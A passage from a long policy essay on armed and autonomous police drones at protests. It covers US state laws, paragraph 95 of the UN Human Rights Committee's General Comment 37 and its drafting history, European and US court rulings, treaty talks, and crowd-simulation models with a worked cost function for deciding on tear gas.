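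But he also argues that a remote officer may understand less, because a camera doesn't convey everything an officer on the street would notice and the operator cannot feel what the force does to someone. American courts also judge police force from the viewpoint of a reasonable officer "on the scene", so on a strict reading a remote operator could not use that defence. Still, Enemark's own example of the phone shows that distance sometimes improves judgement. *‘Drones for good’*, a study of the Dutch national police drone team, found that officers felt physically distant from "real" operations and emotionally distant from the core values of their work, but remained strongly committed to those values. It examined how officers experience the work and did not measure how accurately they judge threats.

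Enemark also argues that an armed drone removes the mildest options. An officer on the street can persuade someone to surrender, push them back with an open hand or handcuff them. A drone that replaces the officer starts with a Taser, a projectile or a chemical. The argument is strong if the drone does replace the officer, but much weaker if it supports officers 20 metres away. Police could require officers to stay that close, but they would then give up much of the safety that justified the drone.

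Enemark's last premise concerns the crowd's reaction. Tear gas can cause panic or a stampede however it is delivered. People may also doubt that the force is necessary when there are no officers nearby to protect, and he suggests that being unable to fight back could make them angrier. The claim about anger is the weakest step, since he offers it only as a possibility and people in Gaza and Haryana did fight back, by attacking the drones. It is not known whether the drones made them angrier than gas from a launcher would have.

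Even if all of Enemark's premises are right, his conclusion depends on what police would do otherwise. An armed drone may be a worse precaution than waiting but a better one than a baton charge into the same street. Enemark shows that armed drones add risks to crowd policing, but not that these risks are greater than those of the alternatives. His argument is most convincing for area weapons such as tear gas.

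Replacing the remote officer with software would keep the advantage of acting without fear, but the software would have to judge whether force was necessary, recognise a surrender and assess the crowd's mood. In the French camera trials of 2024, the software had difficulty distinguishing a fallen person from the pavement.

### What American states allow

Some states have legislated on whether police drones may carry weapons. In 2015 North Dakota became the first to legally allow less-lethal weapons on them, apparently by accident. Route Fifty's *North Dakota* (2015) reports that the original bill banned all weapons on police drones, but an amendment narrowed the ban to lethal ones. That left room for rubber bullets, Tasers and pepper spray. Bills in 2017 and 2019 would have extended the ban to "lethal, less lethal, or nonlethal weapons", in the words of the North Dakota Legislative Assembly's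 *House Bill No. 1231*. Neither changed the rule, and the ban in the 2026 text of Counsel Stack's *§ 29-29.4-05 — Prohibited use* (2026) still mentions only lethal weapons.

North Dakota did tighten its law in another way, through a bill that the governor signed on 29 April 2025 and that also covers ground robots, according to the drone training company USI (2026). Police may now use a less-lethal weapon mounted on a drone or robot only if it "is controlled remotely and cannot be activated autonomously", according to FindLaw's *§ 29-29.4-05. Prohibited use--Exceptions*. They must first adopt a policy naming who can authorise force. The section also refers to preventing an imminent risk of death or serious injury where an officer could lawfully use lethal force, so it may leave little room for using such weapons on an ordinary crowd.

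The rule on activation is strict because it applies to what the weapon can do, not just to how police use it. A drone with an autonomous firing mode would break it even if the police promised to leave that mode switched off. But the rule clearly covers only the last of the five decisions. Software could apparently still label someone a threat, recommend pepper spray and aim it, as long as an officer pressed the button. It is also unclear whether "activated" covers a weapon that an officer authorises to fire but whose computer then picks the best moment.

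An Illinois law, *725 ILCS 167/18* (2023), bans police from putting a firearm, projectile, chemical irritant "or any other lethal or non-lethal weapon" on a drone. Maine, Nevada, North Carolina, Oregon, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin had barred police from using armed drones by 2017, and Florida did so later that year, according to The Verge Today's *Illinois drone weapons facial recognition law*. Connecticut considered a bill in 2017 to let police use drones with deadly weapons in limited circumstances, but a committee defeated it.

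| | Lethal weapons on police drones | Less-lethal weapons on police drones |
|---|---|---|
| North Dakota, 2015 | Banned | Not banned |
| North Dakota, since 2025 | Banned | Allowed only under remote control, without autonomous activation, and with a policy on who authorises force |
| Illinois, since 2023 | Banned | Banned |

A ban on armed police drones may not cover a private company. Florida has such a ban, yet it is paying for pepper-gel drones in its schools, flown by Mithril's own pilots. The Illinois General Assembly's *HB5275* (2026), introduced in February, would extend that state's ban to private operators. Without such a rule, a company guarding a building on a march route could have a weapon that the police are not allowed to use.

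## Legal limits: the United Nations rule on autonomous weapons at assemblies

North Dakota lets police put pepper spray on a drone but forbids autonomous activation. The nearest international rule is narrower because it covers only lethal force. In July 2020 the UN Human Rights Committee declared that police shall never use fully autonomous weapons at an assembly "where lethal force can be used against assembly participants without meaningful human intervention". The Committee's November 2019 draft had also covered less-lethal force, the kind police normally use on crowds.

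The rule is in paragraph 95 of the UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 37* (2020), which interprets the right of peaceful assembly in Article 21 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The Covenant is a treaty that binds more than 170 states. The Committee consists of 18 independent experts, according to the Commonwealth Human Rights Initiative's *UN Human Rights Committee publishes interpretation on the right of peaceful assembly* (2020). They cannot amend the treaty, so a general comment doesn't bind states in the same way.

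The Committee's reading still carries weight. ECNL, a European group that works on assembly rights, calls general comments "authoritative", and the International Court of Justice held in 2010 that it should give great weight to the Committee's interpretations. A government that rejects paragraph 95 therefore has to argue that the Covenant means something else. Enforcing the Covenant is a separate problem. When the United States joined it in 1992, for example, it declared that people could not rely on the Covenant's main articles directly in American courts.

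### What police owe an assembly

Under paragraph 76, police should plan and run their operation so that the assembly can take place as intended, with as little injury and property damage as possible. This is much like the objective a designer has to write. By that standard, the policing of Amnesty's rally in Miami failed, because most of the people expected to attend never got there.

The Committee also limits how police may label a crowd. Under paragraph 17, police should presume that an assembly is peaceful and should not attribute isolated violence to other participants, so if six people in a march of 5,000 throw bottles, the other 4,994 do not count as violent. Under paragraph 18, violence by the authorities does not count against the assembly. Software that measured all violent movement in the picture, including police baton blows, would break that rule.

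Paragraph 74 makes facilitation the basic approach, and under paragraph 75 police should keep channels open for dialogue before and during the event. Organisers may decline to talk, so a risk model should not treat their silence as a sign of risk.

Under paragraph 78, officers should de-escalate situations that might turn violent. They must exhaust non-violent means and give a warning before using force, unless doing so would be manifestly ineffective. Any force must have a basis in law and be necessary, proportionate and non-discriminatory. Police must also take precautions, and those who use force must be accountable for each use.

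Necessity and proportionality are separate tests. Force is necessary only if nothing milder would achieve the lawful aim. If officers in the bottle scene can end the danger by stepping back ten metres, gas is unnecessary. If they can't step back because they are protecting an injured colleague, and only gas would stop the bottles, gas is necessary. It could still be disproportionate if the bottles are plastic and the gas would reach several hundred people, including children. Paragraph 79 also requires force to stop once it is no longer needed, and rejects crude general rules in domestic law, such as an instruction to "shoot for the legs".

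Paragraph 85 allows police to disperse an assembly only in exceptional cases, for example if it is no longer peaceful or if there is clear evidence of imminent serious violence that targeted arrests could not address. Only a duly authorised official may order the dispersal of a peaceful assembly. Under paragraph 86, police should direct force at the people engaged in or threatening violence as far as possible. Paragraph 87 sets stricter rules for area weapons such as tear gas and water cannon. Police may use them only as a last resort, after giving a verbal warning and enough time for people to leave, and may not use gas in confined spaces. Paragraph 88 bars police from using firearms simply to disperse people.

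Paragraph 91 requires a prompt and transparent report after any use of force. If someone was hurt, the report must give the reasons for the force, its effect and its consequences, in enough detail to show whether the force was necessary and proportionate. Albania's Ombudsman has asked the Tirana police for much of this information.

Facilitation is the policing model closest to these duties. Negotiated management fits most of them, but the Committee objects to its central tool, the permit. The Committee accepts a duty to notify the police but holds that having to ask permission undercuts the right of peaceful assembly. Strategic incapacitation fits badly because, under paragraph 82, indiscriminate mass arrests are unlawful and preventive detention is allowed only in the most exceptional cases, with proof that the person intends violence. Even if it never fired a weapon, software that picked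 out people for such arrests could conflict with the general comment.

Three other UN documents add detail, and none is a treaty. The Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms, which a UN crime congress adopted in 1990, tell governments to evaluate incapacitating weapons carefully to avoid endangering bystanders. The UN's 2020 guidance on less-lethal weapons is the source of several of the Committee's rules, including the one on gas in confined spaces. The Model Protocol of 2024, which the UN rapporteur on freedom of assembly produced with two UN offices, turns the duties into practical instructions for law enforcement officials before, during and after a protest. All three assume that an official decides whether to use force.

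### How "less-lethal" dropped out of the ban

Christof Heyns, a South African law professor, led the drafting of the general comment. As the UN's rapporteur on unlawful killings, he had warned about autonomous weapons in 2013. In an interview with Just Security, he said that new technology had influenced the choice of topic, and mentioned less-lethal weapons, surveillance and drones for crowd control.

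The UN Human Rights Committee discussed the weapons paragraph on 7 November 2019. According to its *Summary record (partial) of the 3684th meeting* (2019), Heyns presented a text covering "lethal or less-lethal force", with "meaningful" newly added before "human intervention". Vasilka Sancin proposed saying that police "shall never" rather than "should never" use such weapons, and Heyns agreed. Heyns did not want to bar all armed drones, since one might be tolerable in a hostage crisis, but he reported strong opposition to dropping tear gas on assemblies from helicopters. Another member, Gentian Zyberi, was not sure which existing weapons counted as fully autonomous.

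Nobody in the record objected to including less-lethal force. According to UN Geneva's *Human Rights Committee Concludes the First Reading of Its Draft General Comment*, the experts agreed that autonomous systems able to deliver lethal or less-lethal force were not yet available, but that the text should still prohibit them.

The Committee then invited comments and received 122 submissions. UN Geneva's *Second Reading of Draft General Comment on the Right of Peaceful Assembly* reports that one submission stressed that the general comment should not create additional legal obligations, but does not link this point to weapons. The pandemic interrupted the second reading in March 2020, and the members finished it by video in July. Several rules on force changed between the November draft (Heyns, 2019, *General comment No. 37*) and the final text.

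| Rule | Draft, November 2019 | Final text, July 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully autonomous weapons | Banned if they can use lethal or less-lethal force without meaningful human intervention | Banned if they can use lethal force without it |
| Tear gas and water cannon | Limit the risk to bystanders; no gas in confined spaces | The same, but only as a last resort, after a verbal warning and time to leave |
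| Alternatives to force | Try non-violent means first, as far as possible | Exhaust them and give a warning, unless manifestly ineffective |
| People who resist passively | No specific rule | No force likely to cause more than negligible injury |
| Bullets that need the same justification as firearms | Rubber-coated or plastic | Rubber-coated metal |

The Committee thus relaxed two rules and tightened three, including the one on tear gas. These changes do not show why it dropped "less-lethal", and the final text gives no reason. The summary of the second reading's opening does not mention the weapons paragraph, and neither does UN Geneva's *Human Rights Committee Discusses Revised Draft General Comment* (2020), which summarizes a March meeting with civil society. If members explained the change on the record, the explanation would be in the records of the July meetings, such as the UN Human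 Rights Committee's *Summary record of the 3727th meeting* (2020). Without an explanation, the deletion is poor evidence that the Committee wanted to allow autonomous tear gas.

### Would an autonomous tear gas drone be lawful?

Suppose a police commander activates a drone above the march to the finance ministry at noon. Its software watches for thrown objects, labels the throwers a threat, plays a recorded warning, waits five minutes and drops gas near them if people are still throwing things. The drone is a fully autonomous weapon because the software makes all of these decisions.

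Paragraph 95 bans such systems where they can use lethal force, and police classify tear gas as less-lethal. The ban therefore seems not to cover tear gas, at least when a drone sprays it and drops nothing heavy. The drafting history supports this narrow reading, since the Committee removed words that would have covered gas. A lawyer for the marchers could argue for a broader reading because a falling canister can kill. The UN human rights office, OHCHR, avoids the term "non-lethal" in its guidance because the use of any weapon can have fatal consequences. But if every weapon that might kill someone counted as lethal force, the word "lethal" in paragraph 95 would not exclude any weapon.

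That does not make the drone lawful, because the Committee's other duties apply to all force.

| Duty | What the drone could do | What it could not settle |
|---|---|---|
| Let the assembly take place (76) | Count the people still marching | How much marching to give up to stop the bottles |
| Exhaust non-violent means (78) | Check whether an officer has logged a call to the organisers | Whether a second call would work |
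| Warn and allow time to leave (78, 87) | Play a message and run a timer | Whether people heard it, understood it and could get out |
| Direct force at violent individuals (86) | Locate the throwers | How to keep the gas away from everyone near them |
| No gas in confined spaces (87) | Check a map | Whether a police line has just closed the street |
| Stop when the need has passed (79) | Drop no more canisters | How to take back the gas already released |
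| Be accountable for each use (78) | Keep a log | Who answers for the decision |
| Report the reasons (91) | Save the video and its own scores | Why force was necessary |

The drone could carry out the mechanical part of most duties, and might keep to a five-minute timer more reliably than an angry officer. The duty to use gas only as a last resort is harder to meet, because it requires comparing gas with everything else the police could do. The drone would need information on whether an arrest team was free, whether the organisers' stewards were about to deal with the throwers, and whether the police line could move back. Officers could enter some of this information, but they would then be making much of the judgement themselves.

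The rule on dispersal is an obstacle too. An authorised official has to order any attempt to clear the street, at least while the assembly as a whole is peaceful. Police would struggle to argue that the gas is meant only to stop six people, since several hundred would have to leave to be able to breathe.

Letting the drone release gas on its own would add very little even in the best case for it, where there are no bystanders. In such a case, twenty people with petrol bombs cross an empty yard towards officers who cannot retreat. Talks have failed, everybody has heard the warning, and the wind is blowing away from the nearest houses. Gas might well be necessary and proportionate there, and the software might judge the scene correctly, but a commander watching the same video could release the gas with a button in about a second. In the crowded street, autonomy would make the legal duties harder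 to meet.

The general comment does not expressly prohibit autonomous tear gas, but its other rules leave little lawful use for it. A police force that wanted to use it would have to show how the software satisfied each duty. An explicit ban would be easier to apply, because nobody would have to examine the software's decision after each release of gas.

A police force might also try to avoid paragraph 95 by giving someone a cancel button. Suppose one operator supervises six drones, and each releases its weapon unless the operator cancels within three seconds. The Committee required "meaningful" intervention but did not define it. If the term means the power to make an informed and timely decision on each use of force, this arrangement falls short, because the operator has no time to check who is on the screen and doing nothing counts as approval.

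### Can only a person judge when force is necessary?

Heyns's argument against autonomous weapons in policing applies to less-lethal force too. In the University of Pretoria's *A drone is not a cop*, he said that human rights law limits even force that is unlikely to kill to the minimum each case requires. He also questioned whether a machine could judge when and how to intervene in law enforcement in *A Conversation with Christof Heyns* (Kitharidis and Baykara, 2015).

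Amnesty International took a similar position in 2015 and wanted a ban to cover less-lethal weapons. Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic developed the argument in *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025). They contend that machines cannot weigh necessity and proportionality, calm a situation or distinguish peaceful protesters from violent ones.

The argument starts from the fact that both legal tests depend on circumstances no one writing rules can list in advance. A raised arm may be a threat, a greeting or someone shielding their face. An officer can often tell which from the person's tone, from what happened a minute earlier, or by asking. Officers can also change the situation, for example by persuading someone to put down a bottle, and may be reluctant to hurt a person they can see. If software can do none of this, it cannot establish that the force used is the minimum required.

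Most of these arguments are claims about ability, which is their weakness. The French camera trials support them for the software of 2024, which mistook outstretched arms for weapons, but a future system might distinguish a shove from a rescue better than a tired officer does. An objection based only on error rates no longer applies once the machine makes fewer errors.

Another version of the argument, which does not depend on accuracy, holds that people have a right to have another person take responsibility for hurting them, and that a machine applying force treats them as objects to process. The campaign to which Human Rights Watch belongs calls this "digital dehumanization". The intuition is strong for killing but less obviously extends to a puff of pepper spray, since people already accept some automatic harm, such as the shock from an electric fence. However, a fence does not choose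 whom it hurts, and the area it encloses is not a place where people have a right to assemble.

Defenders of automation reply that human judgement is often bad. Heyns (2013) partly conceded this in *Rapport du Rapporteur spécial sur les exécutions extrajudiciaires, sommaires ou arbitraires*, granting that robots would typically not act out of fear, panic, anger or revenge. A machine can also wait longer, because the police lose only equipment if a bottle hits it. It can record what it sensed and did, while officers may misremember a fight or protect each other.

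The US government's *US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) adds that autonomous functions in military weapons can carry out an operator's intentions more accurately. This may also be true for police, but only if an operator has already decided whom to hit, and that decision is the part of the job in dispute.

These advantages are real, but a remotely controlled weapon already offers most of them. The replies mainly justify moving the officer out of reach or helping the officer aim. They do much less to justify taking the decision away from the officer.

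Full autonomy adds speed, lower staffing costs and freedom from the operator's own anger or prejudice. Speed is of little use where waiting is usually better. Lower costs may lead police to use the weapon more often. Freedom from prejudice would be valuable, but software trained on arrest records can reproduce that prejudice, as the Philadelphia arrests illustrate.

Another advantage of software is that engineers can test it in advance. They could run the same 10,000 recorded scenes through every version and compare the decisions, which nobody can do with a police officer. To test whether those decisions meet the necessity standard, people would first have to agree on which scenes justified force and label them accordingly.

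Bonnie Docherty, of Human Rights Watch and the Harvard International Human Rights Clinic, accepts that soldiers and police officers often commit serious violations. In the clinic's *Urgent Need for Treaty on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, she argues that replacing them with machines would be worse, because people are at least able to uphold human rights and understand the consequences of their actions. Comparing machines with people is the right approach, but no one has measured how they differ in policing crowds. Until someone does, software could check human decisions without replacing them, for example by blocking an officer's shot aimed at head height.

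### Who answers when software fires

At the November 2019 meeting, Heyns asked who should be held accountable when a robot makes a mistake. He told the Committee that it was not well placed to give detailed guidance.

Paragraph 89 makes the state responsible for what its police do, and paragraph 95 makes it fully responsible for any remotely controlled weapon it uses at an assembly. A state that used an autonomous weapon could hardly escape responsibility by blaming the software. Someone who lost an eye could seek compensation, and might win it more easily because the log would show which machine fired.

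Individual responsibility is harder to establish. Paragraph 90 requires states to hold individual officials accountable for violations. In Saint-Ouen-l'Aumône, the officer who fired at a 14-year-old boy faces a criminal charge. If software had fired the same shot, the officer who activated it might not have known that the boy was there. The engineer who set the threshold might have done it two years earlier in another country, and the police chief who bought the system might have relied on a test report. All three contributed to the shot, but a prosecutor might be unable to prove that any of them committed a crime.

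The 1990 Basic Principles offer a partial solution. Under them, governments should hold superiors responsible if they knew, or should have known, that officers under their command were using force unlawfully and did not do all they could to stop it. A legislature could apply the same idea to machines by requiring a named commander to accept responsibility for every release before activating the system. Commanders might then refuse to activate it, which would help show how far they trusted it. However, the named commander could become a scapegoat for a fault no commander could have detected.

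A log helps only if people can understand it. A report that reads "threat score 0.93, threshold 0.90" shows what triggered the release but not why force was necessary. The police would have to explain what raised the score and why milder steps would have failed. If they can't, the report does not satisfy paragraph 91, however complete its data.

### Courts in Europe and the United States

Neither the European Court of Human Rights nor the US Supreme Court has ruled on a fully autonomous weapon. In the cases below, officers made all five decisions. The European rulings matter for France and Albania because both must follow the European Convention on Human Rights.

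In Oya Ataman v. Turkey (2006), police in Istanbul used pepper spray to break up a small, peaceful demonstration that had not given the required notice. The court found that the spray was not ill-treatment in that case, but that the police had violated freedom of assembly by showing so little tolerance. An objective that counts only injuries would not account for this violation.

Abdullah Yaşa and Others v. Turkey (2013) concerned a 13-year-old boy who was hit in the face by a tear gas grenade in Diyarbakır in 2006. The court held that firing a grenade directly at people, on a flat path, was not appropriate police action because it could seriously injure or kill them. It also criticised Turkey for having no specific rules on using the grenades. A machine could follow a rule on firing angles quite easily, for example by using the tilt sensor suggested for gas launchers.

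Ataykaya v. Turkey (2014) concerned a man killed by a grenade in the same city on the same day. The officers had worn balaclavas, and investigators never identified the one who fired. The court found violations of the right to life in both the killing and the investigation. An autonomous weapon without a usable log, or without anyone responsible for it, would create the same accountability problem.

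Supporters of new crowd weapons can also cite a European case, Güleç v. Turkey (1998). Security forces fired from an armoured vehicle during a demonstration and killed a 15-year-old boy. The court criticised the authorities because the security forces had no truncheons, shields, water cannon, rubber bullets or tear gas. The ruling supports equipping police with something milder than a gun, but not automating the decision to fire.

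American law gives crowds less protection against gas. The main test comes from Graham v. Connor (1989), in which the Supreme Court read the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable seizures as requiring force to be objectively reasonable. Judges take the viewpoint of a reasonable officer on the scene and consider how serious the suspected crime was, whether the person posed an immediate threat and whether they resisted or fled. In Barnes v. Felix (2025), the court added that judges must look at the whole encounter, not only the moment of danger. For an autonomous weapon, judges would also consider earlier decisions, such as assigning the label that triggered the warning.

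The test applies only if police have "seized" someone, and police usually use gas to make people leave. In Puente v. City of Phoenix (2024), a federal appeals court held that police had not seized a crowd by dispersing it with airborne irritants. The protesters therefore had to meet a much harder test and show that the police conduct "shocks the conscience". In the states that court covers, an autonomous gas drone might therefore face weaker constitutional limits than an autonomous rubber-bullet gun aimed at one person. Paragraph 87 of the general comment, by contrast, sets stricter conditions for area weapons. Protesters in the United States could still argue that police violated the First Amendment by using gas to punish their message.

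### Treaty talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons in war. According to the British disarmament group Article 36 (2025), the current expert group must formulate elements of an instrument by consensus, without deciding in advance whether it will be legally binding. A single state can therefore block the result. In a comment on an earlier draft, Article 36 (2024) predicted that governments would weaken the text and probably fail to agree on it.

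By September 2026, the group had a draft that combined prohibitions with regulations and emphasised the human role in the use of force. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states at that month's session to adopt it or something stronger, and warned that anything less would undo 12 years of discussion. The group was due to report to the convention's review conference in November.

The talks largely leave out policing. In 2019, states adopted guiding principles that refer to the law of war. Article 36 (2019) criticised them for omitting human rights law, the main legal framework for using weapons outside warfare. Human Rights Watch (2025) objected that a background paper for the talks still discussed human control only in relation to the law of war. It also pointed out that the draft contained no ban on autonomous weapons that target people, although many states and the Red Cross had asked for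 one. Such a ban could have set a clear precedent for police drones.

The talks are also limited in that they concern *lethal* autonomous weapons. Heyns (2017) described an autonomous weapon as a platform that can carry any weapon, including a less-lethal one. A drone that selects people and sprays them with gas uses much the same technology as one that selects and shoots them, so a company could develop the selection software for police without producing a lethal weapon.

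Police regulators could still use some of the drafting. An earlier version called on states to ensure that a weapon's effects were adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to the people responsible for using it. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) reported in January that this passage was no longer in the draft and asked states to restore it. A national law on police weapons could adopt the passage whatever the outcome of the Geneva talks, and the word "explainable" would exclude any system whose operators could not give the reasons that paragraph 91 requires.

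## Writing a policing model into a machine: simulators and a worked example

A machine that decides when to use force would need training, and police could not train it on real marches, so a developer would probably start with a simulated crowd. The software tries an action, the simulated people react, and the software receives a score. After many thousands of rounds, it favours the actions that scored well. It can learn only about reactions that a programmer has given the crowd, so it inherits the programmer's theory of crowds. Nobody is known to have trained a police weapon this way, but the simulated crowds already exist.

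### Epstein's rebels

The best-known one comes from Epstein's *Modeling civil violence* (2002). About 1,100 people and several dozen police officers move at random around a grid of 1,600 squares. On each turn, a person decides whether to rebel by weighing anger against risk. Anger, or grievance, is

G = H · (1 − L)

where H is the person's hardship, a random number between 0 and 1, and L is the government's legitimacy, which is the same for everyone. The person estimates the chance of arrest as

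P = 1 − exp(−k · C/A)

where C is the number of officers in view and A the number of rebels in view, including the person deciding. Epstein set k at 2.3, so that one officer facing one rebel gives a 90% chance of arrest. If R is the person's aversion to risk, the person rebels when

G − R · P > T

with the threshold T at 0.1.

A person with a hardship of 0.8 and a risk aversion of 0.2, under a government with a legitimacy of 0.8, has a grievance of 0.16. Alone in front of one officer, the person faces a risk term of 0.18 and stays quiet. If nine other rebels are in view, the chance of arrest drops to 21% and the risk term to 0.04, and the person joins in.

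The officers have a single rule, to look around and arrest a random rebel. They never arrest a peaceful person by mistake, and they cannot negotiate. Nothing they do changes L, and people leave jail as aggrieved as when they went in.

Software rewarded for keeping the number of rebels low would learn to keep plenty of officers in view, break up groups, and jail the angriest people early. Epstein's own runs suggest this. When he gradually withdrew officers, rebellion eventually broke out. When he slowly lowered legitimacy from 0.9 to 0.2, there was no outburst, because the police arrested the angriest people one at a time. Nobody arrested in these runs was ever released. This is strategic incapacitation with two advantages that no real police force has. Officers always arrest the right people, and nobody resents the arrests.

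The result changes if one line of code makes legitimacy depend on the police. In the German virtual-reality experiments, riot gear alone made marchers see the police as less legitimate. Suppose the person above faces two officers instead of one. With L fixed at 0.8, the chance of arrest rises to 99% and the person is even less likely to rebel. But if the officers' riot gear lowers L to 0.6, the grievance doubles to 0.32, the risk term is 0.20, and the person rebels.

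Epstein wanted to find out whether simple rules could produce sudden outbursts, and they can. He wrote about rebellion against a central authority, not protest marches, and did not claim to measure hardship or legitimacy. But other people can easily reuse his simulation for purposes he did not intend. Mesa's *Epstein Civil Violence Model* is a ready-made version for programmers, in which the default maximum jail term is as long as the whole run. NetLogo, a teaching program, also includes a version, with suggested exercises such as making legitimacy rise with the number of jailed people nearby. Under the social identity account, legitimacy would often fall instead, so a student who changed the sign in that rule would be programming a different theory of policing.

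*Control of complex systems with generalized embedding and empirical dynamic modeling* also uses Epstein's simulated crowd to test a method that controls a system by predicting it from its past behaviour and adjusting one of its variables. The method needs no explicit theory of the system, but it is not neutral here because the past behaviour came from Epstein's formulas.

Epstein also proposed an index of how ripe a society is for revolt: average grievance times the share of people who are quiet, divided by average risk aversion. The index rose before each simulated outburst. Epstein, Steinbruner and Parker (2001) reported in an earlier version of the paper, also called *Modeling Civil Violence*, that it dipped just as major outbursts began. A supplier of police software who wanted to sell the index as a warning would face two problems. A camera can't measure private grievance, and the index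 rises as more people stay quiet, so an angry but orderly march would look alarming.

### A protest on a battlefield simulator

Bui and Mac (2013), in *Toward an Agent Based Distillation Approach for Protesting Crowd Simulation*, adapted the battle simulator CROCADILE, putting police and protesters on opposing teams. Twenty officers guard an area behind a fence, with plastic bullets, tear gas, water cannon and guns shared equally among them. The officers use their weapons if protesters attack or come close.

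| Type of protester | Usual behaviour | After police hit them |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | Follows the leader and avoids the police | Runs away |
| Moderate | Follows the leader and stays with the group | No change |
| Aggressive | May ignore the leader and attack the police | Becomes more aggressive |
| Leader | Moderate in one scenario, aggressive in the other | No separate rule given |

Each type has a set of weights. A passive protester, for instance, gives the leader a weight of 0.5, friends 0.45 and the police 0.05.

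With a moderate leader, the police kept the crowd out and nobody got hurt. With an aggressive leader, the crowd broke through, and 22 protesters and eight officers were wounded. The exact figures may be unreliable, because the set-up lists 81 protesters but the results count 106.

The model builds in the agitator view. The leader's character decides the outcome, so software trained in this simulation would have an incentive to target leaders. It would also learn that hitting passive people is an easy way to thin out a crowd. Police treatment cannot turn the moderates hostile, and the moderates cannot restrain others the way the England fan in Lisbon did when he shouted about pride. The aggressive protesters do react to being hit, so the crowd's behavior is not entirely fixed. But the officers cannot talk to the leader, even though a moderate leader was all they needed.

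### Simulated crowds that react to the police

Later simulations are less rigid. Lemos's doctoral thesis on the Arab Spring extended Epstein's simulation with feedback on legitimacy and a mechanism by which many people lose their fear at once. In *A dynamic model of nonviolent resistance strategy*, members of the security forces can change sides. *Repeated and incontrovertible collective action failure leads to protester disengagement and radicalisation* (2024) simulates repeated encounters between protesters and authorities. When the simulated state addressed grievances quickly, protest continued at a steady low to moderate level, which the study likens to a well-functioning democracy. Software rewarded for reducing protest to zero would score that outcome as a failure.

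Rodríguez and White, whose statistics on American protests came up earlier, also built a simulation that includes two policing models as settings. Under escalated force, police act after few or no aggressive acts by protesters, and each act raises tension a lot. Under negotiated management, police wait longer, and each act raises tension less because the two sides are talking. The crowd contains moderates and agitators. Once tension is high enough, the probability that a moderate turns into an agitator in one unit of time is

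1 − exp(−0.1 · F), where F = police acts / (police acts + protesters' acts + 1)

F is a rough measure of how unfair the police look. If police make one arrest before any protester has been aggressive, F is 0.5, and about 24 of 500 moderates become agitators. If they make the same arrest after nine aggressive acts, F is 0.09, and four or five moderates become agitators.

In one experiment, 500 moderates faced 100 officers. When police did nothing aggressive, no one else did either, and the protest ended quietly. After one aggressive act by police, violence on both sides increased on average. The formula guarantees the peaceful result, because with no agitators and no aggressive police acts, F is zero and no moderate can become an agitator. The experiment is therefore weaker support for restraint than it appears. The simulation also counts every arrest, even a justified one, as an act of aggression.

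Yerlanov and Rodríguez (2025), in *A study of general reaction-advection-diffusion equations*, wrote the two approaches as two sets of equations. They track three quantities across a city square: willingness to protest, curious people who might join, and police or other protest managers. The equations for "enhanced policing" include a backlash term:

A · tanh(P · M − Ψ)

A is the willingness to protest, P the density of curious people, M the density of police, and Ψ the amount of policing that protesters will tolerate. The function tanh ranges from −1 to 1. If P is 1 and Ψ is 2, this term equals −0.76 with one unit of police, which shrinks the protest. With two units it equals zero, and with three it equals +0.76, which makes the protest grow.

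When the researchers lowered Ψ, the protest broke into clusters that kept moving. Police gathered at one cluster, and the protest grew where there were fewer police. In the negotiated version, where Ψ stands for the managers' tolerance of newcomers, lowering it replaced the clusters with an even spread of protest, but at a higher overall level. Yerlanov and Rodríguez conclude that anyone building such a simulation needs to know beforehand how people react to the police, but a developer would hope to learn this from the simulation.

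Even in the negotiated version, the managers' only goal is to reduce people's willingness to protest, as a way of avoiding violence. Under facilitation, by contrast, a large, loud and peaceful march counts as a success. A developer could use these equations in good faith and still train software to make protests smaller.

Rodríguez and White acknowledge that current data make it hard to set their simulation's parameters. A sensible developer would therefore test the software on several simulated crowds built on rival theories and distrust any tactic that works on only one.

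### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose 20 people in a crowd of 1,000 are throwing objects. The software scores each possible action with

cost = a · (throwers afterwards) + b · (people injured) + c · (peaceful people driven off)

and picks the lowest cost. The weights are a, b and c, and every number below is made up.

| Action and theory of the crowd | Throwers afterwards | Injured | Driven off | Cost if a = 1, b = c = 0 | Cost if a = b = 1, c = 0.05 |
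|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back and talk, either theory | 20 | 2 | 0 | 20 | 22 |
| Tear gas, fixed troublemakers | 5 | 15 | 980 | 5 | 69 |
| Tear gas, force turns others hostile | 60 | 40 | 900 | 60 | 145 |

If the objective counts only throwers, the better action depends on the theory of the crowd. Holding back results in 20 throwers either way. Gas results in 5 if the troublemakers are a fixed group, but 60 if force turns other people against the police. Two engineers could therefore agree on the objective and still build machines that do opposite things, because they assumed different theories.

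With the weights in the last column, holding back wins under both theories. Most of the change in the fixed crowd comes from c. If a and b are 1 and c is zero, gas still wins there, 20 to 22. It stops winning once c exceeds about 0.002, the value at which driving off 490 peaceful people counts as much as one injury. Few people would defend a lower value in public, but a designer who leaves out the third term is in effect setting c to zero.

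The designer may not know which theory is right. If only throwers count, gas has the better expected outcome as long as the chance that force turns others hostile is below 27%. Once injuries count as well, that chance has to be below 2.5%, even with c still at zero. A commander who counts injuries would therefore need to be almost certain, rather than fairly sure, that the troublemakers are a fixed group before choosing gas.

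Now suppose the 20 are about to attack bystanders. If police hold back, there are 20 throwers, 80 people injured and nobody driven off, which gives a penalty of 100 with the weights in the last column. If police arrest the attackers, there are 8 throwers, 10 people injured and 50 driven off, which gives a penalty of 20.5. The same weights that favoured restraint at the march now favour force. This fits the lesson of Charlottesville, where police stood back while people fought.

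The weights and the theory of the crowd therefore each encode part of the policing model. An inspector who checked only the weights could approve software with a generous value for c without noticing that its simulated moderates cannot be provoked.

The formula is also crude. A bruise, a lost eye, an officer's broken finger and a child's asthma attack each add one to the number of injured. Nothing that happens the next day is counted. Adding terms to fix this would mean choosing a weight for each one and making an estimate that nobody has good data for.

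### "Last resort" as a constraint

A designer might prefer not to weigh gas against other things at all. Under the UN Human Rights Committee's rules, gas is a last resort, which sounds like a constraint. In code, it might read:

use gas only if d(m) > ε for every milder action m

Here d(m) is the estimated probability that the danger continues after action m, and ε is the highest risk that police will accept. Every milder action must leave a risk above ε. The rule can fail in at least five ways.

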